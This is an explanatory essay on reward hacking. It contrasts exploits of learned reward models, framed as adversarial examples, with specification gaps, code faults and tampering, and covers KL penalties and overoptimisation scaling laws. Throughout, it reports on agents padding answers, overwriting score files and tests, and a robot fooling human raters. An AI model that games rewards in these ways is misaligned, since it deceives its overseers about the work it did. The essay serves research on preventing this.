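# Exploiting learned reward models versus exploiting hand-coded rewards and environment bugs

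## What are reward hacking, learned reward models and adversarial examples?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The part of the program that chooses what to do is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. It takes in a situation, such as the screen of a video game or a user's question, and produces an action, such as a joystick movement or a written answer. The action earns a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that scored well become more likely and actions that scored badly become less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. In a game or a robot task, where one action affects what is possible later, the algorithm aims to increase the total reward over a whole run, and usually counts distant rewards slightly less than immediate ones. The setup is often simpler for language models. *Reinforcement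 Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the prompt replaces the situation, the whole response replaces the action, and many methods simply raise the expected reward of a single response.

The training algorithm optimizes only a numerical reward. The intended objective, meaning what the designers want, affects training only as far as the reward reflects it, so where the reward comes from matters a good deal.

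### Two sources of reward

A hand-coded reward is a rule that people write, such as the score of a video game, the distance a simulated robot has travelled, or the share of a program's tests that pass. No part of it is fitted to data. The simulated robots in Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, came with hand-coded rewards, which were formulas over distances, positions and velocities. When the reward depends on tests, another piece of ordinary software, called the test harness, runs them and reports whether they passed.

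Hand-coded rewards take little compute and anyone can read them, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what formula over a robot's sensor readings would measure success. A person watching the robot could tell a good attempt from a bad one, but training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it would cost too much.

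Christiano and colleagues trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict a person's judgments, and used its predictions as the reward. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of the policy, each one to two seconds long, and said which clip was better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and a whole task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against its latest scores, and contractors then compared new clips of the policy. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way with about an hour of feedback.

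Developers of language models use much the same recipe with written answers in place of clips. They commonly take a trained language model, remove its last layer and attach a new one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that such facts can change, and the human judge preferred that answer. Write r(preferred) for the score that the reward model gives to the preferred answer and r(other) for the score of its rival. The standard training loss for the pair is

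loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is therefore small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the person made. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to about 1.70. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. The underlying formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

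This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the judge's choice exactly as well as 2.0 and 0.5, so a reward model's score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers. The loss also directly constrains the network only on the pairs that people compared. The network extrapolates to every other input, including the new ones that a policy keeps producing during training. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that trained networks typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on.

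### Reward hacking

A proxy is a score that stands in for the intended objective, whether a rule or a reward model computes it. Reward hacking is earning high reward without achieving that objective.

Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at one point, but the reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1, while one that cleans only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, even though the owner values the second result twice as much. Training on this reward would favour the worse robot.

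The example comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which used it to introduce the first formal definition of the term. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if the proxy ranks some pair of policies in one order and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. An incomplete proxy can be unhackable when the set of policies is limited. If the robot's reward had counted both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms could have scored strictly higher on the proxy and strictly lower with the owner. But Skalse and colleagues proved that once the comparison includes every possible policy, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: it ranks all policies just as the true reward does, or one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.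 The theorem shows what could go wrong, but not how likely a particular training run is to find the bad policy.

Their definition refers to two reward functions, and the proxy can be either a hand-coded formula or a neural network. Most writing on the subject has been equally broad. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) drew on a collection of around 60 cases in *Specification gaming*, and used that one name for badly written rewards, reward models that had learned the wrong thing and bugs in physics simulators. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, notes that "reward hacking" covers distinct mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a set of tests and manipulating the environment in which code runs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures the behaviour in language models that run code and edit files, uses the term to mean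 getting high reward through weaknesses in the evaluation process instead of doing the task.

The term "reward hacking" is ambiguous in a second way, which limits what some of the evidence can show. An undated forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes two things that often go by the name. In one, a flawed reward reinforces behaviour during training that the developers did not want. In the other, a model cheats on a task that a user sets in the prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. The two often occur together, since a model may cheat on tests because training rewarded it for doing so, but each can occur without the other. A model can learn to flatter from its reward model without cheating on any stated task, and the post argues that a model can learn to cheat from documents that describe cheating, with no faulty reward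 involved. So a language model's tampering with its tests does not establish, without some knowledge of its training, that a hackable reward produced the habit.

### Adversarial examples, narrowly and broadly

In research on image recognition, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a different label that they had chosen. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set, made for a well-known classifier called AlexNet, the altered pictures look the same as the originals to a human, but the network labelled every one of them an ostrich.

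The method used to find the changes matters as much as their size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to a set of handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and a simple classifier still got 51% right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, chosen for that classifier by an optimisation procedure, reduced its accuracy to zero. Damaging inputs are rare enough that chance is unlikely to produce one, but a search guided by the network's own errors finds them reliably.

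*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a search method that needs much less computation. It calculates whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that does. Changing each pixel by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record was enough to make a network confidently label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

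They also offered an explanation, which is easiest to follow for a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have an average size of m, and every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, each input adds only 0.00007 on average, but the total rises by 7, which may be enough to change the answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness.

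In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a correctly classified input plus a tiny change that makes the classification wrong. Researchers still use the term this way. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with essentially this definition.

A broader definition is also in use. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with no mention of a small change or an original picture. Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, says that he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), he preferred the broad definition but granted that the field had no agreed one. His example was a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag,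 which a leading vision system tagged only as "material". He had not altered any pixels, but he counted the photograph as an adversarial example because he had deliberately looked for an unusual setting that would make the system fail.

Even the broad definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the input must fool the model. Goodfellow includes inputs that were meant to fool a model but failed, because otherwise it would make no sense to ask how often a model resists adversarial examples. The formal definition in *SoK* (2024), a paper on what attackers know about the models they attack, requires success. The paper uses the separate term "grounded" for examples that start from a harmless original. Successful cases are the relevant ones for a comparison with reward hacking, so the useful broad definition is an input, found by search, that makes a trained model give a wrong output.

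Whether reward hacking counts as finding an adversarial example depends on the definition. Suppose a policy writes a bizarre answer from scratch and a reward model scores it highly. This answer is an adversarial example on the broad definition but not on the narrow one, because it isn't a slightly altered version of an answer that the model scored correctly. Some researchers now use the term broadly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), for example, applies it to nonsense text that reward models rate highly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt the broad definition, which refers to machine learning models, but add that deliberately constructed inputs can also fool a hand-written classifier or a human judge. They treat the whole problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being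 useful once it becomes a target. If the term extends this far, hand-coded rewards can have adversarial examples too, and the contrast between learned and hand-coded rewards largely disappears.

### The claim under examination

One claim is that reward hacking resembles an adversarial example only when the reward comes from a learned model. On this view, a scoring formula, a simulator bug or a test harness contains no trained network for a strange input to fool. The program runs exactly as coded, but the code does not capture what the designers wanted.

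An early form of the idea appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that did much to draw attention to reward hacking. The causes it lists include neural network rewards that adversarial inputs can mislead, sensors that capture only part of the world, ordinary software bugs and agents that interfere with the system that computes their score. The paper calls adversarial inputs "just one manifestation of reward hacking", and Leike and colleagues likewise name them as one potential source among others. An exploit can begin with a gap in what the designers asked for, an error in a trained model, a fault in code or interference with the reward signal. At first glance, only the error in a trained model resembles the panda example.

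The likeness is clearest in a case constructed in another forum post, *reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*. It assumes that human judgments are perfect but too expensive to collect for everything the policy does. A reward model trained on those judgments gets some unfamiliar situations wrong, and the policy ends up in those situations because they score well. The goal was described correctly, so the fault lies entirely in the trained network. The post compares this to optimising a picture to look as much like a dog as possible to an image classifier, which produces a picture of something other than a dog.

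The question matters in practice because the two diagnoses need different fixes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes adversarial training for learned rewards, in which developers train a network on the inputs that fool it. For software bugs, it proposes careful engineering and formal checking. Adversarial training can't fix a hand-coded scoring formula, because the formula contains no network to train. And if only some reward hacking involves a fooled model, even a good theory of adversarial examples can explain only that part.

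## Where does the error lie in each kind of exploit?

The argument for treating learned rewards as a special case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a trained model give a wrong output.
2. A trained model's output is wrong when it differs from the target that its developers trained it to reproduce.
3. When a policy learns to collect reward from a reward model's wrong outputs, its training has searched for inputs that produce them.
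4. A hand-coded reward, a simulator or a test harness contains no trained model.
5. Therefore, reward hacking can amount to finding an adversarial example only when a learned model supplies the reward.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. One objection to premise 4 is that a simulator is also a model of the world, even if people wrote it by hand. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, makes a similar point when it distinguishes omissions in the requirements from omissions in the model of the environment.

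Under Premise 2, an output is an error if it departs from the reward model's training target. If an error were instead any departure from the intended objective, hand-coded rewards could be wrong in the same way as learned ones. A reward model can match its training target exactly and still reward behaviour that nobody wants. The conclusion therefore reads "only when" and not "whenever", because a learned reward makes the likeness possible but does not guarantee it.

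### Four sources and a test

An exploit can begin at any step in turning an intended objective into a reward. Designers first express the objective as a rule or as judgments about examples. If they use judgments, they train a network to reproduce them. Programmers then write the code that runs the rule or network inside an environment, and the computer passes the resulting number to the training algorithm.

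A specification gap is a difference between the intended objective and the rule or judgments the designers supplied. A fitting error is a difference between a trained model's output and the target it was trained to reproduce. An implementation fault is reward or environment code that does not do what its programmers intended. Tampering happens when the policy changes the process that computes or reports the reward, instead of changing the behaviour being scored.

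An exploit comes from a fitting error if it would disappear once every trained component matched its training target on all inputs. If the exploit would survive, the source is tampering when the policy changed how the system computes or reports the reward, and an implementation fault when the code does something its programmers did not intend. If neither is true, the error lies in the designers' own rule or judgments.

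The "trained components" here are the ones that help compute the reward. The policy is also trained, but to increase a reward rather than to match a list of correct outputs. Training the policy better would usually make an exploit worse.

Being correct "on all inputs" also takes more than a large amount of data. Leike and colleagues observe that with infinite data from the right distribution, and a large enough model, a developer could learn the correct reward function, if necessary as a giant lookup table. The distribution matters because a model trained on unlimited examples of one kind of input can still be wrong on every other kind. The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that many different reward functions can fit the same human feedback, even when the feedback is unlimited.

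### One boat race, four exploits

In a hypothetical video game, boats race along a course lined with targets. Finishing earns 10 points and each target earns 1. A boat on the normal route hits 3 targets before it finishes, for a total of 13 points. To one side is a lagoon where targets reappear soon after a boat hits them. A boat that circles there until time runs out never finishes, but it hits 20 targets and scores 20 points, so training favours circling. The example simplifies the behaviour of a real agent in the game CoastRunners.

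The circling boat exploits a gap in the specification, because the designers wanted boats to win races but wrote a rule that rewards points. The program adds up the points correctly, as its authors intended, and the boat has not interfered with the scoring. The reward has no trained component, so the imagined improvement would not remove the exploit. The designers could make finishing worth more than circling by raising the finishing bonus above 17, but only for a race of this length. If the race lasted twice as long, the lagoon would yield 40 points and the bonus would have to exceed 37.

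Now suppose that the developers also want a language model to answer players' questions about the race. They train a simple reward model on example answers. Each answer has a quality and a length, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and the target score is the quality alone. The reward model computes

score = w₁ × quality + w₂ × length

and training has to find the weights w₁ and w₂. In the examples, better answers happen to be longer, so much so that quality and length are always equal. An answer with both at 4 has a target of 4. The model gives it 4w₁ + 4w₂, which is correct as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the same condition makes every other example come out right. Weights of 1 and 0 fit the data perfectly, and so do weights of 0 and 1.

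One common choice among perfect fits is the one with the least norm, meaning the smallest w₁² + w₂². Here both weights are 0.5, and their squares sum to 0.5, compared with 1 for the weights 1 and 0. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, reaches the same answer if both weights start at zero, because quality and length are equal in every example and so each step moves both weights by the same amount.

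The trained model gives a score of 5 to an answer with quality 0 and length 10, but only 1 to an answer with quality 1 and length 1. A policy trained on these scores will learn to pad its answers. If the model matched its target on all inputs, its weights on quality and length would be 1 and 0, the padded answer would score 0, and the exploit would disappear. The exploit therefore comes from a fitting error, even though the model scored every training example correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes the same danger in real reward models, which can generalise badly from correctly labelled data.

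More examples with equal quality and length would not change the weights. Adding one padded answer with a target of 0, a simple form of adversarial training, would correct them by forcing w₂ to 0 and therefore w₁ to 1.

Suppose the designers of the boat race meant to award the 10-point finishing bonus once, but a programming mistake awards it on every frame the boat is on the finishing line. At 30 frames a second, a boat that stops on the line for two seconds collects 600 points. This reward has no trained component either, so the exploit survives. But the error is now an implementation fault, because the code does something the designers did not intend. The code alone could not establish this, because the same lines would correctly implement a bad rule if a designer had asked for 10 points per frame. In that case, the error would be a specification gap.

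The last variant stores the score in a file that the agent steering the boat can change. The agent writes 1,000,000 into the file and leaves the boat at the start. Replacing the game's rule with a flawless reward model would not help, because the agent could overwrite the model's output just as easily. This is tampering, and the developers can stop it by removing the agent's access to the file.

Only the padded answer disappears under the test, as the argument predicts. The other three exploits don't need a trained model at all.

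### When the reward model is right and the raters are wrong

Not every exploit of a learned reward comes from a fitting error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, retells an example from the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and the people judging its attempts saw the scene from a single camera. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

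A reward model that reproduced those people's judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the trick, so the exploit didn't require any error in the learned network. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which improved the judgments themselves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* describes the general problem that developers train reward models to reflect what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits those people.

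Nobody can build a reward model that is right on all inputs, so developers need a substitute for the test. One option is to show the suspicious output to the raters. If they reject something that the reward model scored highly, the reward model does not match its target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes language models trained on human feedback that produced text scoring very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters, which points to fitting errors.

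The same check would have missed the robot's claw, because it fooled the raters themselves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* warns that human approval usually serves both to train a reward model and to evaluate it, so training and evaluation tend to fail in the same cases. Raters can expose errors in how the model fits their judgments, but someone with a better view of the task has to find errors in the judgments themselves.

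### How earlier work drew the lines

Researchers had noticed most of these differences by 2016, although they did not always separate them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* opens its discussion of reward hacking with a buffer overflow, an implementation fault in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. An agent that found one in its reward function could use it to get an extremely high reward.

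The paper's list of causes also includes learned rewards that have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". The padded answer is a small example, with length as the dimension. Two other examples in the list are a cleaning robot that earns reward for using bleach and pours it down the drain, which is a specification gap, and a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. The paper groups all four sources under one heading because, from the agent's point of view, a bug is part of how the environment works, so exploiting it is a strategy like any other.

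*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also contains a forerunner of the sorting test. It places reward hacking among the failures in which maximising the designers' objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This takes the reward as given and assumes that the agent learns perfectly from it. The sorting test instead assumes that any learned parts of the reward were learned perfectly, so it can be used to distinguish a badly fitted reward model from a bad rule.

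A year later, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, began with four examples that come close to the four sources. One was the real boat race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. A third agent hijacks the channel that delivers its reward, and a fourth misreads its supervisor's actions and draws the wrong conclusion about what the supervisor wants. The paper then deliberately combines them into a single problem, reward corruption, with one formula:

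observed reward = C(true reward)

Here C is a corruption function that can differ between situations. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. On the boat's loop, C turns a low true reward into a high observed one. Where nothing is wrong, C leaves the reward unchanged.

Everitt, Krakovna and their co-authors proved that if the corruption function C could be anything, no agent could do well by learning from observed rewards alone. For any world, they constructed a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and C changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, so it behaves the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, and an agent that averages 0.9 in one averages 0.1 in the other. In the worst case, any policy falls short of the best possible result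 by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

The agent receives the same kind of number whatever went wrong, which is a good reason to study all corrupted rewards together. It also means that the reward numbers in a training log cannot show on their own whether a reward is genuine, let alone why it isn't. To apply the sorting test, an investigator needs information from outside the log, such as what the raters thought of an answer or what the programmers intended a piece of code to do.

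Leike and colleagues divided these exploits differently. In reward gaming, an agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Adversarial inputs to the reward model fall under gaming, though Leike and colleagues noted that an agent may not be able to give the reward model any input it likes, as a researcher attacking an image classifier can. The agent would then have to produce the misleading observations by acting in its environment.

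Leike and colleagues' category of gaming therefore includes both the padded answer and the circling boat, and the comparison to adversarial examples applies to only part of it. They separated gaming from tampering because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward model would in principle solve gaming. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so developers may instead have to protect the software, the hardware and the human feedback. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between a reward that correctly measures what it was built to measure but captures its designers' aims poorly, and interference with the measurement itself.

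Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, group human feedback, AI feedback and programmed checkers together again. For all three, they define a "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward. They argue that the basic instability comes from using an imperfect proxy for the true objective, whichever source supplies it. They sort exploits by what the policy manipulates, from surface features such as length to the tools and tests in its environment.

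Their formula fits all four boat-race exploits, because each one earns more than it deserves, but it doesn't distinguish the one that retraining the reward model would remove. Sorting exploits by cause is more useful for that, while sorting them by target may help someone decide what to monitor.

### Exploits with more than one source

Real exploits often have several causes. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Leike and colleagues note that an agent could in theory use it to give itself a higher score. The bug is an implementation fault, and rewriting the score is tampering. Fixing the bug or blocking the agent's access to the score would be enough to stop the exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* asks studies of reward hacking to report whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Here, a successful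 repair would show that one cause was necessary but would not rule out others.

The boundary between tampering and gaming is also hard to draw. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) set out to study tampering separately from gaming, and divided it into changing the reward function and changing the information that the reward function receives. In one of their hypothetical examples of the second kind, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. They concede that feeding a reward function false information is also a form of gaming. The car's exploit involves a faulty receiver, a corrupted input and a rule that rewards the reported position instead of the real one.

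The robot's claw is similarly hard to classify. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* presents it as ordinary exploitation of a flawed reward. Under the definition used by Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors, it could arguably count as tampering with the input, because the claw blocks the view that the judgments depend on.

Specification gaps and implementation faults also overlap, partly because authors use the word "specification" differently. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) includes the choice of training environment in the specification of a task, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* counts bugs in training environments among "subtle misspecifications". Dharna and colleagues try to separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, because a flawed reward needs to be replaced and a flawed environment needs to be repaired. But they describe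 the boundary as "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment together define the task. In the imaginary boat race, the designers could increase the finishing bonus or stop the targets from reappearing, and either change would make finishing the more rewarding option. These disagreements don't affect the main claim, because the exploit survives the sorting test whether it counts as a gap or a fault.

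Mixtures that involve a fitting error matter more. Wang and colleagues trace language models' tendency to write too much to both human raters and reward models. Raters may prefer long answers because length suggests thoroughness, and reward models learn this preference. The reward model for players' questions can illustrate how such causes combine. Suppose the raters let length count for a fifth of their judgment, so that the target becomes 0.8 × quality + 0.2 × length. Quality and length are still equal in every training example, so the data are the same as before and the model again learns a weight of 0.5 for each.

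The padded answer scores 5, as before. A model that matched the raters on all inputs would give it 2, still more than the 1 it would give the short answer with some quality. Three of the five points therefore come from the fitting error and two from the raters. Perfect fitting would shrink the exploit without removing it, so a plain yes or no would be incomplete. If the raters had let length count for half, the same weights would match their judgments exactly, and the entire exploit would be a specification gap. Inspecting the network would not distinguish the three versions, because their weights are identical.

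The test sorts exploits by cause, not by harm. Tampering, which may sound like the most alarming of the four sources, hurts nobody when an agent edits the score of a toy boat race. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a hypothetical policy that is rewarded for making money on the stock market and might gain the most through illegal manipulation, such as placing fake orders to move the price. The program that computes its reward could still measure the profit correctly.

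## How does a policy exploit a learned reward model?

An error in the reward model's fit does harm only when the policy produces an answer that triggers it. Training makes this likely because it moves the policy away from the answers the reward model learned from and then favours whichever answers score highest.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons usually cover answers that the starting policy wrote, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for similar answers. As training changes the policy, its answers come to differ from those the judges compared. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) attributes the policy's exploitation of the reward model to this shift.

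The reward model scores some of these unfamiliar answers too low and others too high. Training makes the underrated answers rarer and the overrated ones more common, so the policy increasingly produces answers whose scores are too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of this selection. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is then

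expected quality = score × V(quality) / ( V(quality) + V(error) ),

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5. The other 1.5 points are luck.

In this model, quality still rises by half a point for every point of score, so the policy improves less than its score suggests but never gets worse. Quality can fall only if the errors grow or change in kind as the policy changes. This happened with the padded answers in the previous section, where length stopped tracking quality once the policy began to pad. Gao and colleagues suspect that this second kind of failure, which occurs outside the training data, caused most of the declines they observed.

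An error that adds the same amount to every score is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that the size of a proxy's errors matters less than whether they favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

### What the KL penalty limits

The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises

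average score − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy),

where the number β sets the price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To calculate it, take each possible answer, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

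Suppose the starting policy writes a poem in 1% of its answers and prose in the rest. If training raises the share of poems to 50% and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the policy writes only poems, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. The penalty grows as training makes rare answers common, which helps keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

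But the penalty measures only how much the policy's probabilities change, not whether those changes are good. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting any reward, while a very small, well-aimed change could alter its behaviour substantially. In their experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true quality was no better than without the penalty. They add that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

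Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which the penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy fails completely. For example, the starting policy might write a worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model might overrate that answer by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats, though its other 999 answers are no better than before.

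Whether a policy can score very highly while staying close to the starting policy depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little divergence from the starting policy. If the reward model's errors cause the heavy tail, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting policy. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the divergence penalty makes the best policy's true quality grow without limit.

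Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, they also searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that used the best result in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. This is evidence against very large gains from small divergences, but the penalty could still fail to prevent exploitation. The researchers think real errors probably do depend on quality, and conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

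### The overoptimisation curves

Developers can't see true quality fall unless they measure it, and asking people to judge answers at many points in training is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to track how true quality changed.

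This design isolates fitting errors. The gold model supplies both the training labels and the final scores, so the experiment has no equivalent of a robot's claw that fools the raters. Gao and colleagues call this omission their main limitation, but it is useful here because any decline in the gold score must come from the gap between the trained reward model and the gold model. The setup may still be unrealistic, since the two models are similar networks and may share errors that people would not.

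The experiment compared two ways of optimising. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, while best-of-n sampling draws n answers to each question from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the starting policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

Let d be the square root of the divergence. The gold model's score, measured as a gain over the starting policy, closely followed two formulas:

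best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first term, a·d, is the gain that optimisation would bring without the loss in the second term. The loss starts small and grows faster than the gain.

For best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward at d = 2 is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8, and reaches zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. The reward model's score rises throughout. These constants are chosen for easy arithmetic. A distance of 5 means a divergence of 25 nats, and reaching it by sampling would take about 200 billion answers per question.

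The curve for reinforcement learning declines more gradually. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about 1.4 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero when d = 7.4. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

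A small experiment with arithmetic puzzles supports the view that the learned reward causes the decline in performance. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to combine three or four numbers into a target value, once with an exact reward and once with a reward model trained on that reward. The policy kept improving with the exact reward. With the reward model, it improved for about 2,500 steps, then its accuracy fell below its starting level as it produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

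Wang and colleagues describe the rise and fall in true quality as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* is more cautious, and cites an analysis in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy. Both can be right, since the analysis covers what imperfect proxies can do in principle, while Wang and colleagues describe what researchers have usually seen.

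### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made reward models harder to exploit, but they had no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

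√( min( log M, K ) ).

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. The policy could safely move further while K is below log M. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the extra movement, and the policy risks optimising errors.

The log M comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a quality drawn independently from the same bell curve. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers and gives no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the highest-quality answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M draws from a bell curve grows only about as fast as the square root of log M.

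To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured true quality at the best choice of n for each reward model. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained almost as much as √log M, so the evidence for choosing between those two is much weaker.

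Either way, the returns from more comparisons diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. The assumption that answers are independent is a strong one, since real reward models learn about one answer from judgments of another. Even so, the curve fitted real reward models well, which suggests collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make heavy optimisation safe.

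### Searching for errors on purpose

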